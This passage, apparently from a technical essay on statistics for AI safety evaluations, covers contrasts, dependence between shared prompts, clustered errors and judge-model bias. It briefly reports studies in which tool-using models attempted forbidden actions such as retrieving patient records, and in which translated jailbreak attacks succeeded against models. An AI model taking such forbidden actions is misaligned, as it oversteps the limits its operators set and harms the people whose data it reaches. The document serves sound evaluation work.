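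Newcombe's interval combines the Wilson limits of the two models. Bowyer and colleagues mention it as a good but less convenient option. In this example it runs from −3.7 to 0.04 points for the new model minus the incumbent. Because the interval includes zero, the new model could be as safe as the incumbent or much less safe, and it has not had enough runs to tell which. A developer with unequal runs and scores near 100% should use Newcombe's interval, or at least check that the Bayesian result doesn't depend on the starting assumption.

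### How to divide a fixed number of runs

A developer can also make the numbers of runs unequal on purpose. A contrast's variance is Σ cᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ, and one more run of model i reduces it by about cᵢ²σᵢ²/nᵢ². For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is smallest when an extra run of any model would reduce it by about the same amount, so nᵢ should be proportional to |cᵢ|σᵢ.

For one contrast between a new model and the average of k incumbents, the weights are 1 for the new model and −1/k for each incumbent. If the variances are equal, the new model should get k times as many runs as each incumbent, which is half of all runs.

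The answer is different for k separate comparisons, each with variance σ²(1/n₀ + 1/nᵢ), where n₀ is the new model's number of runs and nᵢ is incumbent i's. An extra run of the new model improves all k comparisons, while an extra run of an incumbent improves only one. The total variance is smallest when k/n₀² = 1/nᵢ², so the new model should get √k times as many runs as each incumbent, which is the rule mentioned earlier for Dunnett's method.

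The table compares three ways of dividing 10,000 independent runs between a new model and four incumbents, all with rates near 96%.

| Division | New model | Each incumbent | Standard error against the average | Standard error against one incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| √k rule | 3,333 | 1,667 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Half to the new model | 5,000 | 1,250 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

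The √k rule is a good compromise for a developer that plans a pooled contrast but also wants to publish a scorecard. It gives the most precise individual comparisons, and its standard error for the comparison with the average is only 0.03 points above the minimum.

These calculations assume that every run uses a new item. Developers often get extra runs by repeating the same items, which averages out the variation between attempts but not the variation from the choice of items. Suppose a model with a rate of 96% answers 1,000 items once each, and half the variance comes from differences between items. The standard error is 0.62 percentage points. A second attempt at every item reduces it to 0.54, and further attempts cannot reduce it below 0.44. Using 2,000 different items would reach 0.44 with one attempt each.

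New items also add less information if they closely resemble the old ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small language model sets of 100 school maths problems, with 16 attempts at each problem, so every set used 1,600 runs. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.65 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each.

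## Dependence between runs, prompts, judges and related models

Most of the standard errors so far treat the models' results as independent. But developers usually give every model the same prompts, and models often do badly on the same ones, so the earlier formulas understate the precision of a contrast. Repeated runs and near-duplicate prompts can make a contrast look more precise than it is. A shared grader can also bias it, and more runs won't remove that bias.

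### Contrasts on shared items

Suppose K models each attempt the same n items once, and the items are independent draws. The covariance matrix Σ has one row and one column for each model. Its diagonal holds the variance of each model's scores, and the other entries σᵢⱼ measure how far models i and j tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Two contrasts with weights a and b then have covariance

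a′Σb / n,

which is the total of aᵢbⱼσᵢⱼ over every i and j, divided by n. Setting b equal to a gives the variance of a single contrast.

The simplest case is compound symmetry, in which all models have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Every entry of Σ then contains ρσ², and the diagonal entries contain a further (1 − ρ)σ². The common part contributes ρσ² times the sum of the a weights times the sum of the b weights, which is zero because each set of weights adds up to zero. Only the diagonal part remains, so the covariance is

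σ²(1 − ρ) a′b / n,

where a′b is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ. Orthogonal contrasts therefore stay uncorrelated when the models share prompts. Each contrast also has only 1 − ρ times the variance it would have if every model had its own prompts. With ρ at 0.5, the standard error falls by 29%, as much as doubling the number of items would achieve.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction and recommends paired analysis wherever two models have answered the same questions. (One of his worked examples puts the fall in variance at one-third for a correlation of 0.5, but his own formula gives one-half.)

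Pairing scores by question improved precision moderately in the MMLU-Pro data that Mandujano Reyes analysed. The standard error of a difference between two of the six models was typically 1.28 points, compared with about 1.6 if each model had answered a separate set of questions. That implies a correlation of about 0.37 between two models' scores on the same question. An F-test that uses the pairing gives F = 4.45, while one that ignores it gives F = 2.90.

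### Analysing a contrast item by item

The analyst does not have to estimate Σ to benefit from shared prompts. For each item, they apply the contrast's weights to the models' scores on that item:

dᵢ = c₁sᵢ₁ + c₂sᵢ₂ + … + cₖsᵢₖ.

The contrast is the mean of the n values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. The test is an ordinary t-test with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Miller's paired formula is the same calculation with weights of 1 and −1.

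In this invented example, a new model and four incumbents answer the same 1,000 harmful requests:

| Number of items | New model's answer | Incumbents with a harmless answer | dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 928 | Harmless | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 40 | Harmless | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 12 | Harmful | 3 of 4 | −0.75 |
| 20 | Harmful | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The new model has a harmless response rate of 96.8% and the incumbents average 95.7%, so the contrast is 1.1 points. The values of dᵢ have a standard deviation of 0.129, which gives a standard error of 0.41 points and a test statistic of 2.7 (p about 0.007). An analyst who had only the overall rates and treated the models as independent would get a standard error of 0.64 points and a test statistic of 1.7 (p about 0.09).

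The 20 items on which all five models failed account for much of the difference. They lower every model's rate but add nothing to the contrast, so they are not evidence about which model is safer. Readers of the Fable 5.1 table cannot do this calculation because Anthropic does not publish item-level scores. If all the models in it received the same prompts, the margins calculated earlier for its contrasts may be too wide.

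### When some of the models are related

Compound symmetry is unlikely to hold when some models share a developer or lineage, because they tend to fail on the same prompts. Suppose a new model and two incumbents from the same developer have correlations of 0.8 with one another and 0.4 with an outside incumbent, and all four have a variance of 1. The developer plans two contrasts, with the outsider last:

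- the new model against the three incumbents (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓)
- the two related incumbents against the outsider (0, ½, ½, −1).

The products of the weights add up to zero, but a′Σb is 0.267. Before dividing by n, the contrasts have variances of 0.356 and 1.1, so their correlation is 0.267 / √(0.356 × 1.1) = 0.43.

If the prompts happen to suit this developer's models, they raise the new model's score relative to a pool that includes the outside model, and they also raise the two older models' scores relative to the outside model.

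The relationships also affect how many items the developer needs. The difference between the new model and a related incumbent has a variance of 0.4/n, and the difference between the new model and the outsider has a variance of 1.2/n. The comparison with the outsider therefore needs three times as many items for the same precision.

### Sphericity and separate error terms

The textbook method for models tested on the same items is the repeated-measures analysis of variance. It estimates one error variance from all the models and uses it for every contrast. In the example, this pooled estimate is the average variance minus the average covariance, or 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Multiplying by the sum of the squared weights gives a variance for each contrast:

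| Contrast | Correct variance × n | Pooled variance × n | Pooled standard error | False positives at the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model against the three incumbents | 0.356 | 0.533 | 22% too large | 1.6% |
| Related incumbents against the outsider | 1.1 | 0.6 | 26% too small | 15% |

The test of the contrast the developer cares about most would have only 66% power instead of the 80% it should have. The developer would also report false differences between its older models and the rival three times as often as it should.

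The pooled estimate is right for every contrast only if the differences between all pairs of models have the same variance, a condition called sphericity. Compound symmetry guarantees sphericity, but TIBCO's *Assumptions and Effects of Violating Assumptions* points out that sphericity does not require it. Models can have different variances if their covariances compensate. In the example, the differences have variances of 0.4 or 1.2, so sphericity fails.

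Software often reports the departure from sphericity as ε, which equals 1 when sphericity holds. Here ε is 0.67, but even at 0.97, with four models, the worst-affected contrast can have a false positive rate of about 8%. The usual correction multiplies the degrees of freedom by ε. This helps with the overall F-test, but not with a single contrast in a large evaluation, because the cut-off is 1.96 with either 3,000 or 2,000 degrees of freedom.

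The better remedy is to use a separate error term for each contrast. *A Priori and A Posteriori Tests on Repeated Measurements* (Scheirs, 1992) recommends this, together with conservative tests, to limit false positives, and notes that educational research journals had hardly recognised the problem. The item-by-item method uses separate error terms automatically, because it calculates each contrast's standard error from that contrast's own values of dᵢ. Two contrasts can still be correlated, but the analyst can measure this by correlating their item-level values.

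### How strongly models' errors correlate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both answered incorrectly, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

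Sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them.

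Models from different developers can also make very similar forecasting errors. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Small gaps between correlations this high matter because the variance of a difference depends on 1 − ρ. If the three models' errors have equal variances, the standard error of the difference between Claude and Gemini is 20% larger than that between GPT-4o and Claude.

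Neither study measured harmful answers. The correlations in Σ depend only on whether both models fail, not on whether they choose the same wrong option. A developer should calculate these correlations from its own item-level scores rather than assume that models with different names are unrelated.

### Items that resemble each other

The item-by-item method assumes that the items are independent. They are not if the developer wrote many of them from one template or translated the same prompt into several languages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such groups of items. For a contrast, the analyst adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n:

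SE = (1/n) √( Σ_clusters ( Σ_items (dᵢ − d̄) )² ).

If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If they are all in the same direction, each cluster counts as roughly one observation.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in many languages. At a ratio of 1.88, MGSM's 2,500 items give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Anthropic's harmful-request test covers seven languages, so its margins of error may also be too narrow if its prompts are translations of one another.

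These ratios apply to single models' scores. Clustering often affects a contrast less, because difficulty shared by every model cancels out. But if one model is unusually weak on one subject, as Fable 5.1 appears to be on illegal substances, that weakness remains in the contrast.

In an extreme case of dependence between prompts, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expands 200 harmful seed prompts into a test of more than 200,000 prompts in 60 languages. All versions of a seed share its content, so each of the 2,000 bootstrap rounds draws seeds with replacement, keeps all versions of each seed together and recalculates the result.

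Against one model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, 13.7% of the translated attacks succeeded, with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. About 2,000 independent prompts would give the same precision. Counting only one prompt per seed and language still leaves 12,000 prompts, and treating those as independent would have given a margin of 0.6 points instead of 1.5. A developer can use the same method for a contrast by drawing the same seeds for every model in each round.

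Neither method works well with few clusters. For a set built from ten templates, the cut-off should be 2.26, from a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, and even then the interval is only rough.

### Repeated runs of the same item

If a developer runs every model K times on each item, the variance of a contrast has two parts:

Var(ψ̂) = ( V_data + V_pred / K ) / n.

V_data is the variance, across items, of the contrast between the models' expected scores. V_pred comes from random variation between attempts at the same item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Sharing items between models reduces the data noise in a contrast because similar models score low on the same items. It does not reduce the prediction noise because each model's answers are sampled independently.

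This makes repeated runs more useful for a contrast than for a single model's score. Take two related models with rates near 96% and 1,000 shared items. Suppose half of each model's variance comes from differences between items, and these item-level parts have a correlation of 0.9 between the models. One run per item gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points for the difference between the models. Ten runs per item reduce it to 0.28, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.20. New items are still more efficient, since 5,500 items with one run each would also reach 0.28, but repeats are useful when good items are scarce.

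The analyst has to average the runs for each item before calculating the standard error. Treating all 10,000 pairs of runs in the example as independent would give 0.21 instead of 0.28.

Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than paired data noise. For two models with accuracy near 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest significant difference is about 12 points without pairing and 8 with it. Also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

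Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, and the analysis does not account for clustering. Safety tests may behave differently. If a model always refuses a request, or always complies with it, that item has no prediction noise, so repeating it would not help. A small pilot with a few runs per item would show how much noise repeated runs could remove.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models access to tools and tested whether they attempted forbidden actions, such as retrieving patient records, under three system prompts. Comparing each pair of prompts within each model made 18 planned comparisons. Each configuration had three runs, which the main analysis pooled as if they were independent. After Bonferroni correction, 16 of the 18 comparisons were significant. Keeping only one random run per configuration left 13 of those 16 significant.

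The team acknowledges that pooling made the standard errors too small. But the fall from 16 to 13 probably overstates the problem, because discarding two-thirds of the runs also reduces power. Averaging the three runs would have avoided this. The 84 configurations for each model and system prompt are also two wordings of each of 42 scenarios, and the same scenarios appear under all three system prompts. An analyst could average the results for each scenario under each system prompt and compare the prompts scenario by scenario, which would account for the dependence and benefit from the pairing.

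### Mixed models and the missing question term

A mixed model handles shared items and clusters in one analysis. Mandujano Reyes describes each score as the sum of an overall mean, effects for the model, the cluster and the question, and random variation. The cluster and question effects are "random", meaning the analysis treats the clusters and questions as samples from larger populations.

Analysts can easily leave out the question effect by mistake. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a version with effects only for subject categories, and the typical standard error of a difference was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired analysis. An analyst using the larger figure would think they needed about 46% more questions. The category effect hardly helped because it is the same for every language model, so it cancels out of a contrast.

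That cancellation can also make the analyst overconfident. The mixed model assumes that, apart from random variation, the gap between two language models is the same in every cluster. Mandujano Reyes presents Miller's clustered formula for a difference as a special case of the mixed model, but that cannot hold if one language model is unusually weak on one subject. The analyst would then need to add a random effect for each combination of model and cluster. The mixed model also assumes that every pair of language models is equally correlated, so it has the same problem with related models as the pooled error term. For a planned contrast, the item-by-item method with clustered standard errors is simpler and assumes less. A mixed model is more useful when some language models lack results for some items.

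### Which judging errors cancel out

Developers often use another language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. Let q₁ be the share of harmless answers that the judge correctly passes, and q₀ the share of harmful answers that it correctly fails. A model whose true harmless response rate is θ then has an expected measured rate of

Jθ + (1 − q₀), where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1.

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for every model, the constant 1 − q₀ cancels out of a contrast, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the true difference is still multiplied by J. With a J of 0.8, a true lead of 2 points is measured as 1.6. A test for any difference remains valid, although it has less power, but a non-inferiority test is no longer valid. With a margin of one point, a new model that is 1.2 points less safe would appear only 0.96 points less safe, and with enough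 runs it would be more likely to pass than it should be.

Errors that differ between models are a bigger problem. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 2% of the new model's harmless answers, perhaps because they contain detailed safety advice, but only 1% of the incumbents'. With rates near 96%, the contrast then understates the new model's performance relative to the incumbents by about one point, and adding more runs doesn't correct this.

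Fiedler gives an example in which two language-model judges reversed the result. They graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate when scored against the known correct answers, but the judges' grades put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with both 95% intervals well below zero. Both judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. Recognising a harmful answer may be easier than checking biology, but a gap of one or two points between safe models leaves much less room for error.

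### Correcting for judge error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. If p̂ is the measured rate, the corrected rate is

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1).

Their confidence interval accounts for sampling error in both the test set and the calibration set. Even with unlimited test runs, the size of the calibration set limits the precision. Suppose a judge correctly passes 98% of harmless answers and catches 90% of harmful ones, based on 1,000 human-labelled answers of each kind. If 96% of a model's answers are truly harmless, the margin of error cannot fall below about 0.95 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.3 would take about 10,000 labelled harmless answers.

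Using one calibration set for all the models would be cheaper and would make a contrast more precise, because most of the calibration error would cancel out. Lee and colleagues' correction allows this if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct, and not on which model wrote it. That assumption fails in Fiedler's biology example, where correcting with a shared calibration set moved the estimated gap further in the wrong direction, to −33.0 points with one judge and −21.8 with the other. A different method, with separate human labels for each model, gave 14.9 and 13.7 points, which had the right sign but were about three times too large.

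Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ, but this check can miss a problem. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the difference in J was not significant with either judge. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge.

For models that rarely fail, a developer could have people check every answer that the judge marks as harmful, plus a random sample of the rest, without telling them which model wrote each one. If an evaluation has 4,000 items and the judge marks 96% of answers as not harmful, people would check about 160 flagged answers per model, plus the sample. Some evaluations don't need a judge. Cartagena and Teixeira used code to detect forbidden tool calls, so the style of a model's answers could not affect that measure.

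### Whether judges favour related models

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns of a conflict of interest when a model grades a safety-trained version of itself or a close relative. The evidence for such favouritism is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own family, but it found no such favouritism in Llama or Mistral judges. The models it studied are now old. Gemma 4, one of the judges in Fiedler's biology example, underrated Gemma 3.

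A judge may also give related models higher scores because their answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with more reliable "gold" judgments of the same answers, and finds that writing style influences how strongly a judge favors its own answers.

A judge's bias can depend on its capability relative to the model it scores, as well as on their lineage. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer that keeps an old judge could therefore underrate a new, more capable model.

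*MHSafeEval* (2026) looked for favouritism in a test of mental health safety. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed on whether a reply was harmful for 60% of GPT-3.5's replies and 62% of Gemini 2.5's. The similar figures suggest no favouritism, but they do not show which judge was more lenient. Such low agreement is also a serious problem.

The most practical check is to recalculate the contrast with judges from different model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that also tests the models it uses as judges, compares failure rates under each judge separately. Neuwinger and colleagues regraded 5,000 answers with two judges from another model family. The new judges agreed only moderately with the original about which attacks had succeeded (0.40 and 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement), mainly because the original was stricter. But safety training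 still reduced the success rate under both new judges, by an estimated 6.5 to 17.0 points, compared with 8.4 to 13.7 under the original.

### Claims about a model and claims about a training method

All these standard errors describe how a result would vary with other items or other runs, so they suit a claim about particular models, such as "the new model gives fewer harmful answers than these four existing models". A claim that a training method makes models safer also covers untested models. For that claim, the models are the sample, and there are usually very few of them.

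Neuwinger and colleagues trained open models from several developers on their multilingual safety data. The table shows one model from each of three developers, with averages across 60 languages:

| Model | Successful attacks, before and after | Change, in points | Refusals of benign prompts, before and after | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% to 1.4% | −8.9 | 10.3% to 6.3% | −4.0 |
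| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% to 2.0% | −13.9 | 4.5% to 5.3% | +0.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% to 2.9% | −18.6 | 2.7% to 19.8% | +17.1 |

Chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain the fall in successful attacks for any of the three models. But the table provides only three observations for estimating the average effect on models of this kind. Their mean is a fall of 13.8 points, with a standard error of 2.8. With two degrees of freedom, the critical t-value is 4.30, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 26 points. For refusals of benign prompts, the interval includes both large increases and large decreases. Testing the same three models on many more prompts would hardly narrow either interval.

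Kim and colleagues' results also show how much the number of models affects precision. Across 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement by 0.022, with a standard error of 0.005. A separate task with 20 models and a different measure of agreement gave a similar estimate, 0.021, but the standard error was 0.012 and the effect was not significant.

The three models in the table also had only one training run each, so the results do not show how much the effect would vary if the team retrained them with different random seeds. To make a claim about a method, a developer should train several pairs of models, with and without the method, and analyse one difference per pair. This is feasible with small models but very expensive with frontier models. A developer that trains only one large model per generation can claim that its released model is safer, but not that the new training method was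 the reason.
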